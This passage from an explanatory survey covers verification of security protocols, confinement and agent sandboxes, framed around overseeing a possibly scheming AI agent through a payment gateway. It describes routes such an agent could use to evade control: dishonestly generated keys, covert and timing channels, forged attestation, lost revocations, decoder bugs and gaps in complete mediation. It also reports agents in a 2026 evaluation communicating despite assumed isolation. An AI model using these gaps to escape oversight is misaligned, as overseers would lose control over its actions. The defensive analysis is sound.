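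| Re-signing | Turn another person's signature on an unknown message into their own signature on it | RSA-PSS |
| Colliding signatures | Make a key and a signature that verifies for more than one message | ECDSA, Ed25519 |

These all follow from the design of the schemes, not from programming mistakes, although some software libraries add checks that block them. All except malleability involve a key that the dishonest party controls.

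An early draft of the protocol Let's Encrypt uses to issue website certificates shows the consequences. A website's owner proved control of the site by signing a random token from Let's Encrypt and publishing the signature in the site's public address records. Let's Encrypt fetched the signature and checked it with the key on the owner's account. An attacker with an account could request a certificate for the same site, receive a new token, and construct a key that made the owner's published signature valid for that token. Let's Encrypt would then have issued the attacker a certificate for the owner's site, although nobody had forged a signature. A researcher reported the flaw six weeks before the major browsers began to trust Let's Encrypt, and the designers replaced the signature with a hash of the token and the account's key.

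With the usual equation, Tamarin verifies the flawed draft. Jackson and colleagues list six earlier computer-aided analyses, published between 2006 and 2017, that had missed attacks of this kind. Two of the attacks were new. One affected a handshake for web services that Microsoft researchers had verified in ProVerif in 2006. A dishonest participant could pass off a client's request as its own, and the server would then encrypt the reply for that participant. The proof had covered this case, in which the client and the server are both honest. The other let colluding routers misrepresent the path that data had taken through a network. The designers of that protocol agreed that the flaw was serious and changed the protocol.

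In the payment example, the effect depends on whose key the gateway is checking. The owner's software generates her key honestly, so ordinary unforgeability is enough to stop the agent from forging an approval. If the agent generated its own key, unforgeability does not guarantee that its signature on a request is valid only for that request. The gateway could still refuse every unapproved payment, but the signature would give a judge in an accountability protocol weaker evidence of what the agent requested.

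The modelling gap is fairly easy to close. Jackson and colleagues wrote a symbolic model that assumes only the properties included in the standard definition. For an honestly generated key, genuine signatures verify and forgeries fail, and repeating a check always gives the same answer. In every other case, the attacker decides whether the signature verifies.

Jackson and colleagues tested the stricter model on six variants of Station-to-Station, a key exchange protocol. With the usual equation, Tamarin proved three security properties for all six variants, but only one variant kept all three in the stricter model. Tamarin took between 1 and 13 seconds on each of the repaired versions of the three real-world protocols, so the stricter model is fast enough to use on protocols of this size. An attack found in the stricter model may be impossible with every known signature scheme, because the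 attacker can declare that a check succeeds. The researchers suggest reading such a result as "Not Proven".

### Hashes, encryption and shared keys

Other primitives have similar gaps. *Advancing Security Protocol Verification* (Dax, 2025) collects joint work on refined symbolic models of hashes, authenticated encryption and key encapsulation.

| Primitive | Protocols examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
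| Hash functions | 20 | Ten main attacks, all on four of the five protocols studied in depth |
| Authenticated encryption | 8 | Ten unwanted behaviours, six of them new; two of the six are infeasible with known techniques |
| Key encapsulation | 4 | Three protocols need more than the standard security definition provides |

The usual model of a hash function has no equations, so two different inputs never share an output, and an output reveals nothing about its input. Real hash functions can be much weaker. Finding two inputs with the same MD5 hash takes about 2¹⁸ steps, which a laptop can do almost instantly. SHA-256 has no known weakness of that kind, but it allows length extension, so someone who knows the hash of a secret text can compute the hash of that text with more added at the end. In 2009 researchers used length extension against the photo site Flickr, which authenticated requests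 with a hash of a secret.

Dax's refined model covers 264 combinations of weaknesses, and the software searches for the weakest combination that breaks a given protocol. Many of the attacks it finds are variants of known ones, and several depend on outdated hash functions or careless handling of message formats. A tamper-evident log is safer than the table might suggest. It mainly requires that nobody can find two entries with the same hash, and the best known way to find such a pair with SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

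Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the recipient detect changes to it. The standard definitions draw the key at random and keep it from the attacker, so they don't cover a sender who chooses the key. This gap affected Facebook's system for reporting abusive messages, which relied on the encrypted attachment as evidence. Researchers showed in 2018 that a malicious sender could prepare one encrypted attachment that decrypted to an abusive image under one key and a harmless image under another, and Facebook then changed the system.

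Dax and his collaborators then asked whether a dishonest group member could send one encrypted message that decrypts to different texts for different members. They found that the designs of WhatsApp groups and the social network Scuttlebutt allow this, although whether it works in practice depends on details of the software and the encryption scheme. WhatsApp replied that such behaviour was outside its threat model. That may be reasonable for a chat group, where a dishonest member can cause confusion in many other ways. It would be a poor answer for an overseer who keeps encrypted messages between agents as a record, because the record is useful only if everyone who decrypts it gets the same text.

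Key encapsulation lets two parties agree on a shared key, and designers increasingly use it to resist quantum computers. The sender uses the recipient's public key to create a fresh secret and a ciphertext, and the recipient recovers the secret from the ciphertext. The standard definition guarantees that an outsider cannot distinguish the secret from random bits, but not that the secret belongs to only one recipient.

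Dax and his collaborators found that this omission matters for a key exchange protocol in the documentation of Kyber, a leading encapsulation scheme. A starts a session with a dishonest party C, who recovers A's secret and encapsulates it again for B. A and B finish with the same key, but A believes that it shares the key with C. The attack closely resembles Lowe's attack on Needham-Schroeder, except that C does not learn the final key. The protocol appears to be secure with Kyber itself, but the attack works if an engineer substitutes certain other schemes that meet the same standard definition. The engineer could not learn of this risk from a proof that assumes perfect encapsulation.

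These results show that published proofs that assume perfect cryptography have missed real attacks. They do not show how often this happens, because the protocols were not a random sample. A simple test for weak hashes flagged only one of the 20 protocols, but Dax thinks that test would miss most attacks.

### Proofs that give a probability

The main alternative to refining the symbolic model is to connect the proof to real cryptography. In 2000 Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway proved the first theorem that did this. They showed that if two messages look the same in the symbolic model, no efficient program can tell the corresponding bit strings apart, except with negligible probability. Their attacker could only read messages, which honest parties had encrypted under shared keys. Later theorems of this kind, known as computational soundness results, cover attackers who also alter and invent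 messages.

Such a theorem supports a symbolic proof only if the protocol and its primitives meet the theorem's preconditions. Blanchet notes that the primitives must have unusually strong security properties to match their ideal versions. The protocol must also avoid certain patterns, such as key cycles, in which a key encrypts itself directly or through a chain of other keys. Hash functions are especially difficult to include. According to Dax, only two soundness results cover them, and both treat a hash function as a source of perfectly random outputs.

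Some preconditions also exclude the insider. Hubert Comon-Lundh, Véronique Cortier and Guillaume Scerri observed in 2012 that all existing soundness results for symmetric encryption assumed that the attacker used only honestly generated keys. They proved a result without that assumption but had to extend the symbolic attacker's powers. An engineer who cites computational soundness in support of a control protocol should therefore check whether the theorem covers dishonest parties that choose their own keys.

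A direct computational proof does not assume perfect cryptography. In CryptoVerif, the user states the security assumption for each primitive, and the proof can assume nothing else about the primitives. Such a proof could not have succeeded for the flawed Let's Encrypt draft, as long as the model let the attacker register a key it had made itself. A successful proof bounds the attacker's chance of success in terms of the number of sessions and the chance of breaking each primitive.

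Dax considers computational tools promising but not yet able to handle the complexity of real communication protocols. That seems somewhat too pessimistic, since researchers used CryptoVerif on a draft of TLS 1.3 in 2017. But these tools don't search for attacks, so a failed proof leaves the user unsure whether the protocol is broken or the proof needs more work.

The gateway gives a simple example of a probability bound. Suppose the system has N = 1,000 honest signing keys, and an attacker can forge a signature under any given key with probability at most ε = 2⁻¹²⁸. The honest parties also generate q = 2⁴⁰ random 256-bit nonces to tell approvals apart, and a repeated nonce could let an old approval pass as a new one.

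The first change of game rules out forged signatures. It alters the attacker's chance of success by at most ε for each key, and for all the keys together by

N × ε = 1,000 × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹¹⁸.

The next step assumes that all the nonces are different. There are about q²/2 pairs of nonces, and the two nonces in a pair match with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. The chance of any repetition is therefore at most about

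(2⁴⁰)² / 2 × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁷⁹ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹⁷⁷.

The sum is still about 2⁻¹¹⁸, or 3 in 10³⁶, because repeated nonces add almost nothing. If the attacker can succeed only through a forgery or a repeated nonce, this is its total chance of success. That chance is so small that a symbolic model loses very little by treating it as exactly zero.

An agent that holds its own key can sign a harmful request with probability 1. Its signature is not a forgery, so the calculation does not include it, and longer keys would not make it less likely. The bound covers the other parties' keys, including the owner's. Its second part covers only nonces that honest parties generate, because a dishonest agent doesn't have to choose its nonces at random.

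### Flaws outside the cryptography

A model can leave out something important even if the cryptography works perfectly. Dax, Cas Cremers and Aurora Naska found an example in SPDM, a standard that computer components use to check each other's identity and firmware and to set up encrypted connections. Chip makers such as Intel and Nvidia have adopted it.

SPDM lets two devices set up a connection in one of three modes, using certificates, public keys exchanged in advance, or a secret key they already share. The researchers first modelled each mode separately, and Tamarin proved every property they wanted. When they combined the modes in one large model with 71 rules, Tamarin found an attack.

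The attacker starts a connection in certificate mode and finishes it in shared-key mode. The responding device does not check that the mode has stayed the same. It uses keys from the first half of the exchange, which the attacker knows, and accepts the attacker as an authenticated partner. The attacker needs no secret key or false certificate. The researchers carried out the attack on the standard's official reference software, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The designers corrected the standard, and Tamarin then proved the main properties of the combined model in under three hours.

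The proofs for the individual modes were all correct, but the attack required a transition between modes, which none of those models included. A control protocol with separate procedures for routine approval, emergency approval and crash recovery could have the same problem if its designers verify each procedure only in isolation.

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks for over a decade, had a different omission. A device and an access point use a four-message handshake to confirm that they both know the network's secret and to agree on a fresh session key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side correctly identifies the other.

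In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the KRACK attack. The device installs the session key when it receives the third message, and then starts numbering its encrypted packets. If its reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted the numbering. An attacker could cause this by blocking the reply. The encryption uses each packet number as a nonce, so the device encrypted different packets with the same key and nonce, which can reveal their contents.

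The 2005 proof was still correct after KRACK, because the session key remained secret and both sides had identified each other correctly. The flaw was in how the key was installed, which the proof did not model. Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger later built a Tamarin model that includes key installation and nonce reuse, and proved that the corrected protocol resists KRACK.

Revocation in the payment example can have a similar gap. A protocol proof can show that the gateway accepts a revocation only from the owner and that an attacker cannot forge one. But if the model ends when the gateway accepts the message, the proof does not show that the gateway stops using the agent's key or keeps the revocation after a restart. If the gateway lost the revocation, a scheming agent would not need to attack the message.

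### Keys that are supposed to stay in the chip

Some control protocols also idealize hardware. MAGIQ relies on trusted hardware to protect the user's signing software. Other designs use attestation, in which a processor signs a statement that identifies the software it is running. An overseer could use attestation to check that a remote machine is running the approved gateway or the declared AI model. The processor is meant to keep the signing key secret even from the machine's owner. Symbolic models usually represent this secrecy by including no rule that gives the attacker the key.

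Physical attacks published in autumn 2025 undermined that assumption for widely used server processors. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail each placed a device between a processor and its memory, using equipment that cost from about $50 to less than $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys from Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that approved software is running in a protected environment. TEE.fail also showed that this could defeat attestation for AI workloads on Nvidia's graphics processors.

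Part of the cause was another gap between ideal and real encryption. To save time, these processors use memory encryption that produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is stored at the same address. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them, whereas in the usual symbolic model an observer without the key learns nothing about the data.

Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access are outside the threat models of these products. Such attacks are much less of a danger when the agent can act only through software, because it cannot attach a device to a circuit board. They remain a concern for an overseer who depends on attestation from a machine in somebody else's building. The people who run that machine have physical access, and they may be the ones whose claims the overseer wants to check.

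A protocol model can include this risk by adding a rule that reveals the attestation key, just as other models reveal an agent's key. The theorem then needs the explicit assumption that the processor, and in effect anyone who can open the machine, is honest. Even when the key is safe, a scheming agent that runs its declared model passes attestation, just as it passes Zhou's replay check.

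## Whether every effect of the agent passes through the checked interface

Attestation can establish that a machine runs the approved gateway, but not that the agent can act only through that gateway, a property called complete mediation. Proofs that assume nothing about the agent depend on this property more than on any other, because they cover every request the agent could send but not actions it takes without sending one.

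Let M be the set of effects that the gateway checks, and E the set of effects that the agent can cause. Complete mediation means that

E ⊆ M.

Anyone can find M by reading the gateway's code. E is much harder to find, because it depends on everything the agent can reach, including other programs on the machine, network connections and old credentials that were never deleted. A single effect outside M makes the condition false, and a scheming agent has much more reason than an honest one to look for such an effect.

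### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this condition for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure it leaked none of that data. He wanted a method that worked for any program, including one designed to leak. He also noticed that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike poor performance of the program's job, which shows up as wrong output.

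The simplest rule Lampson considered was total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even a routine request to the operating system can reveal something to others. His weaker rule lets the program call trusted programs, but requires the customer to confine any untrusted program it calls. Under this rule, an agent is not confined if it can start an untrusted helper program that is unconfined.

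Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which a confined program could leak.

- **Storage channels** use something that one program can write and another can read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. His example was the bill for the program's services, which its owner has to see.
- **Covert channels** are "not intended for information transfer at all". His example was the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

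In the payment example, the log is a storage channel, the amount of an approved payment is a legitimate channel, and the time the gateway takes to answer is a covert channel. (Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, for both storage and timing channels.)

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and his own list contained the six examples he could think of. He argued that the operating system could block the covert channels it knew about, for instance by slowing a program to a rate set by the customer, but he expected this to be inefficient. According to a lecture summary from Purdue University, Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975, concluding that engineers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones carried an unreasonable performance penalty.

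Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A rate limit protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a one-gigabyte file would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

A covert channel carries information but cannot make a payment by itself, so it threatens rules about secrecy or about keeping agents apart more than it threatens a spending limit.

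### What seL4's proofs establish

The seL4 kernel is the best-documented attempt to prove confinement for real software. A kernel controls which memory each program may use and which other programs it may communicate with. If the owner runs the agent and the gateway as separate programs on seL4, the kernel can ensure that the agent communicates only with the gateway.

The seL4 project describes several machine-checked proofs, each with conditions on how the owner sets up the system. Three of them matter most here.

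| Proof | What it establishes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes | The owner uses one of the verified configurations |
| Integrity | No program can change data without authorization | The owner has not given isolated programs write access to each other |
| Confidentiality | No program can learn another's information without authorization | The programs run in separate domains, each with fixed time slots |

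Confidentiality needs a comparison between two runs. Suppose that states s and t look the same to the agent and differ only in the bank credential that the gateway holds. The property is then

for all such s and t: what the agent observes from s = what the agent observes from t.

If an agent observes the same things whatever the credential is, it cannot learn the credential from those observations, however clever it is.

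According to slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre whose staff built seL4, the first version of this theorem for the kernel's C code applied only if the owner switched off direct memory access and device interrupts and fixed the communication channels between programs in advance. A system that has to communicate with a network card needs arguments beyond that version of the theorem.

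seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs still take for granted. Most of it lies at the kernel's edges.

- The kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel. The proof assumes that they are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have put the kernel into a correct initial state. The proof starts after that.
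- Devices that can access memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or well behaved. Otherwise one could overwrite the kernel.
- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 team states that this is false, so the confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the model.

The project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code that the verified configurations rely on, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. They also found defects in configurations that the proofs do not cover, such as multicore versions. This record is strong evidence that the proofs work, and a reason to expect that the remaining faults in any verified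 gateway will be in its assumptions.

### Timing channels

Researchers have worked longest on the assumption about timing. seL4's verification has no concept of time (Heiser, Klein and Murray, *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, 2019), so two runs can count as identical even if one is slower. The difference in speed can carry information because processors contain hardware whose only purpose is speed. A cache, for example, keeps recently used data where it can be read quickly, so one program's speed can depend on what another program just did.

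If an innocent program reveals a secret this way, security researchers call the leak a side channel. A covert channel in the strict sense is the worst case for the defender because it involves an insider, such as a scheming agent, who sends information deliberately.

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that operating systems should separate programs in time as systematically as they separate them in memory. Ge and three colleagues built this design into an experimental version of seL4. It gives each domain its own part of the larger caches. When the processor switches domains, the kernel resets the smaller caches and similar state, then waits until a fixed time has passed so that the length of the switch doesn't leak information. The method was largely effective, but common x86 and Arm processors held some state that no instruction could reset. Other researchers later added a suitable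 instruction to an open-source processor, which required 0.4% more silicon.

Proving that such a design works is harder than proving a rule about payments. Moon and Varshney could prove that their policy holds for a simple abstract machine and carry the proof over to a detailed one, because the policy constrains each step. A proof of secrecy does not carry over this way, because a specification might allow a function to return any number, and a program that returns the bank password would satisfy it.

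seL4's original confidentiality proof avoided this problem with a specification that leaves no observable choice open. That is impossible for timing, because chip makers deliberately leave the exact behaviour of caches unspecified. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, instead used a generous estimate T of all the memory addresses that the system might touch while a domain runs. If P is the part of memory reserved for that domain, the main requirement is

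T ⊆ P.

The estimate may include a whole table when the kernel reads only one entry, as long as the table lies inside P. The proof then covers every possible sequence of accesses to the addresses in T, so the actual sequence need not be known. If the hardware meets a stated contract, no domain can affect another's timing. The result applies to one processor core and to domains that do not communicate, and it does not show whether seL4 meets the requirement.

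That last step is still unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reports that the team's original plan had left more than 685 breakages in seL4's existing proofs. A new approach removed the main cause, but the proof for the kernel's abstract model is in progress, and the proof for its C code has to follow. The *Time Protection* project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that develops seL4, calls timing channels the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems and states that current hardware does not allow complete protection.

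A finished proof of total isolation would still not cover the payment gateway, because the gateway has to send replies to the agent. Sison's team is also studying one-way communication, and found that shared memory can leak information from the receiver back to the sender, because reading a message changes the contents of the cache and the sender can detect the change. Copying each message between separate areas of memory closes this channel but adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page. The team is now testing hardware support that might reduce the overhead.

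### Where agent designers draw the boundary

Several 2026 papers on agents adopt Lampson's premise that the confined program may be hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as untrusted and assumes it may attack the software that confines it. Its boundary includes every interface through which an agent reaches a protected resource, including files, commands, network connections and stored data. Its trusted computing base includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor that applies the policy.

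They also classified eleven attacks on real agents by the security principles each violated. Three attacks violated complete mediation, and all eleven violated control over the flow of information. In one case, the coding tool Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for a network-testing command that could also send out secrets. That was a mistake in the policy rather than in mediation. All eleven attacks came from outsiders who manipulated an agent, so the counts may not apply to an agent with aims of its own.

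No single level is ideal for the boundary, because a lower boundary makes mediation easier to establish but the policy harder to state. An operating system can observe every file that a program opens, but it cannot determine whether opening the file serves the owner's purpose. A payment gateway receives requests in terms that match the owner's policy, but it cannot observe a program that the agent starts elsewhere.

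Three other designs put the boundary in different places. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent reach AI models, tools and storage only through three adapters. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) puts the final check in the component that holds the credentials for outside services. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trusted program on the owner's computer that checks each action and records it in a tamper-evident log.

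| Design | Condition for complete mediation | Outside the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| AgentKernel | The agent has no credentials or direct access to tools, models or storage outside the adapters | Side channels, physical attacks and a compromised operating-system kernel |
| AID-Guard | The operator's inventory includes every credential, process and network route that can produce a protected effect | Routes missing from the inventory, side channels and a compromised host |
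| *Right to History* | The agent runs without administrator rights | Anyone with administrator rights, who could stop the program and rewrite its log |

All three papers argue for their security properties in prose. Zhang leaves machine-checked verification to future work, and Tong and colleagues add a finite search for counterexamples. A machine-checked proof would make the arguments more reliable but would not change the middle column of the table.

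Zou and colleagues describe their boundary as "non-bypassable by construction", yet their threat model assumes that the attacker cannot bypass the adapters. They state that mediation is incomplete if an agent keeps a credential of its own, however narrow the adapters are. "By construction" is a fair description of the design, but each operator has to ensure that the agent cannot bypass the adapters in the actual deployment.

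Keeping the credentials away from the agent makes the condition much easier to meet. Suppose the bank accepts only requests that carry the gateway's credential. An agent that finds an unexpected network connection to the bank still cannot pay anyone, because the bank refuses the request. The operator then has to protect one secret instead of finding every route to the bank. This works only for effects that need a credential, and many do not. An agent may be able to post text on a public website or delete a local file without one.

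Tong and colleagues' prototype compares a deployment with an inventory but does not look for routes missing from it, so the operator still has to check for those. The inventory for their test deployment had 39 items, of which 20 passed and 19 did not apply. As a control, the researchers changed an outside service through a separate route with its own credential, and the change went through. Inside the protected system, they submitted 44 attacks on behalf of a fully compromised agent, and AID-Guard blocked them all while admitting all 44 matching legitimate requests.

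### What a complete boundary costs

Few papers measure how much usefulness is lost, but AID-Guard reports large losses. In its strictest setting, where a request has to match an action the user approved in advance, the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. Hempel and colleagues saw a similar drop when Kairos refused everything its policy could not approve. In a separate experiment, a looser setting of AID-Guard completed nine or ten more harmless tasks than the strictest one, and the researchers observed no unsafe effects in its 864 episodes. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from how narrowly the user has to specify each action rather than from the boundary itself.

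AgentKernel also limits an agent to the permissions that its developer, its operator and the current context all allow, and each new kind of capability needs a new adapter. Zou and colleagues argue that these limits make agents more useful overall, because operators who trust the boundary will grant wider access to tools. That may be true for a company that would otherwise ban agents, but a programmer who already lets an agent use everything would mostly notice the restrictions.

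Under Zhang's design, an agent cannot have administrator rights, which rules out some system maintenance, and only people can create new agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a drawback of tracking information through a language model. When a model combines data from several sources, a cautious tracker has to give the output every restriction that applied to any of them. After a few steps almost everything is restricted, and the agent can send almost nothing. The usual remedy is to allow exceptions, but the researchers call deciding which ones to authorize a longstanding challenge.

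A narrow payment agent loses the least capability, because it needs only one credential, which the gateway can hold. The operator of a general coding agent must choose between a long inventory and a much less capable agent.

### The July 2026 incident

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a July 2026 internal evaluation had been communicating with one another, although their developers had assumed they were isolated.

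The incident shows that an experienced developer's belief that a boundary holds is not enough to establish complete mediation. It does not refute any published proof, because a theorem that assumes complete mediation does not apply where mediation is incomplete. When a paper makes this assumption, a reader should ask who checked it in the deployment, how they checked it, and whether anyone has checked it again since the last change.

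People have drawn different lessons about containment from the incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to incomplete mediation and related failures, and concludes that it does not show that containment is inherently ineffective. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' own safeguards for the evaluation, so the evaluation relied more on isolation than ordinary use might.

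The second reading fits the evidence better, since the agents never faced a boundary that met the stated principles. But it gives only limited reassurance to anyone running a general-purpose agent, because the same researchers accept that such a boundary is difficult to build and validate, particularly around large, general-purpose services. It would be much easier for a payment agent whose only connection is to a small gateway, but the incident provides little evidence about that case.

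## Whether the proof reaches the software that runs

Even if every request from the agent reaches the gateway, and a proof shows that the gateway never pays without the owner's approval, the proof may not cover the machine code that the processor runs. A compiler produces that code from source code that an engineer wrote. A proof may cover only the protocol design, or it may extend to the formal model, the source code, or the machine code itself.

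### From the design to the machine code

PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes verification as a range of levels, from protocol designs to machine code, each with its own properties and tools. For the payment gateway, the levels would look roughly like this.

| Where the proof stops | What it covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol design | The messages and the order of the checks | The program leaves out a check, or forgets a revocation when it restarts |
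| Specification of the program | What the program should do with every input | The source code behaves differently on some inputs |
| Source code | The program as the engineer wrote it | The compiler mistranslates it, or a library it calls misbehaves |
| Machine code | The instructions that the processor executes | The processor differs from its formal description, or the operator installs another version |

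The ProVerif results for SAGA and the Tamarin results for AITH apply to the protocol designs. Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow follows the steps of the real software but does not cover the Python program that runs. The main seL4 proof reaches the C source code.

To carry a result all the way down, someone has to prove that each level does only what the level above allows:

behaviours of the machine code ⊆ behaviours of the source code ⊆ behaviours of the specification ⊆ behaviours of the design.

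If all three inclusions hold, a rule that is true of every run of the design, such as "no payment without an approval", is also true of every run of the machine code. (Secrecy needs a stronger argument, as the seL4 team found with timing.) A single gap breaks the guarantee. For example, the design may treat an amount as a whole number of any size, while the source code stores it in 32 bits when comparing it with a $200 limit. A 32-bit number starts again from zero at 2³² = 4,294,967,296, so an amount of 4,294,967,396 cents would count as 100 cents and pass the check, even though the proof about the design would still be correct.

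The gap between an algorithm's specification and the code that runs is particularly large in cryptography. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that shipped code rarely looks like the clean algorithm in a standard, because engineers rewrite it for speed, for particular processors, and so that its running time does not reveal secrets.

Compilers are large programs too, and they have bugs. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 by feeding randomly generated C programs to widely used compilers. The team also tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, and found errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover. An engineer who wants a guarantee about machine code can either use a verified compiler or verify the compiler's output directly. The second approach works with any compiler, but it requires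 a formal description of what every processor instruction does.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington used code review and testing to examine IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Such systems spread data over several computers and must keep it consistent when messages are lost or machines fail. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

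None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocol code. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools. In one system, the proof relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but the shim used a transport that sometimes delivers duplicates. In another, the build tool could report a successful check when the prover had crashed.

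The proofs in the study seem to have eliminated errors in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. But the systems still failed because the proofs relied on false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues found that these assumptions concerned a small part of the trusted computing base, so they could concentrate their testing there. Their test tool automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

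A payment gateway would also have a shim, which would decode each request, store approvals and revocations, and send instructions to the bank. Bugs in the decoder would be especially serious because the agent writes the requests. Ordinary users might never send a request that triggers such a bug, but a scheming agent could look for one.

### Signal's security goals in compiled code

By late 2026, AI had made proofs about compiled code much easier to produce. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. Earlier tools also worked at this level, including CryptoBap (Nasrabadi, 2025), which verifies protocol implementations directly in the machine code of two processor families. The libsignal proofs are the first to connect the security goals of a widely used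 protocol to the unmodified code of its implementation.

Their system has three main parts.

1. An AI agent, guided by people, writes specifications of the code in Lean.
2. A formal semantics describes what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture that most phones use.
3. A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel, the small program at the core of Lean, checks it against the approved specification.

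The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (In their announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) give a lower figure, over three million.) The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the trusted part in 130 hours, but the proofs would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

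The trusted computing base also includes Lean's kernel, the processor, and the operating system the program runs on. The 26,000 lines are only the part that people wrote or approved for this project.

The proofs cover two parts of Signal's protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people's devices agree on their first shared key. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. Both combine conventional cryptography with methods meant to resist quantum computers.

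EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains how the work divides between the two kinds of model.

| | Computational proofs | Symbolic proof of handshake secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the protocol | The handshake together with the ratchet | The handshake |
| Attacker | One without a quantum computer | One who has a quantum computer in the future |
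| Main properties | Confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security | Secrecy of the handshake |
| Cryptography | Stated assumptions about each primitive | Perfect within the model |

The strongest results therefore concern an attacker without a quantum computer. The result about a quantum attacker uses a symbolic model, so it does not bound the probability that a real quantum-resistant scheme fails.

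The researchers also tested whether their theorems would fail for programs with real errors. They reintroduced two historical bugs into test versions of the program, and the agents produced machine-checked proofs that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. A proof of violation is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the theorem. Two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known, but the test rules out the worst possibility, a specification so weak that any program satisfies it.

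The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the current code they examined, according to a WIRED report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The work took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. For comparison, the seL4 proof took 20 person-years.

Chaudhuri and colleagues verified a harness, a small command-line program linked with libsignal that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. According to VPNLab.io (2026), in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proofs leave out group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels and key generation. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could compute them, and the theorems would no longer apply. The apps also contain their own compiled copies of the library, so a proof about the harness's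 machine code does not automatically cover the machine code on a phone.

The Signal result's method is more useful to an overseer than its theorems, which are about protecting two honest people from a third party. The method should also work for a gateway's rules about payees and amounts, which are simpler than Signal's security goals, so a developer can reasonably attempt a proof about the gateway's compiled code.

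### Proofs for 123 libraries

The October 2026 study by Anthropic, conducted with the formal-methods firm Theorem, covered far more software. Its 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and other faults. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Tom Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*).

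The Anthropic team describes part of the work as turning tests into proofs. A proof that a library behaves properly covers every input that meets the proof's conditions, not just the inputs somebody tested. During this work, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though OSS-Fuzz continuously tests the libraries it covers.

The study established security properties of individual libraries, but it did not show that the code achieves the goals of a protocol, which the Signal proofs did. If a gateway used one of these libraries to decode requests, the proof could rule out certain decoding faults, but an error in the gateway's own code could still make it pay the wrong supplier.

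Together, the two studies would have helped with many of the shim bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, because it is now practical for engineers to verify code that they used to leave unverified. Somebody still has to know where the boundary between verified and unverified code is, and two disputes in 2026 concerned developers who had described it badly.

### What "formally verified" covered in SP1

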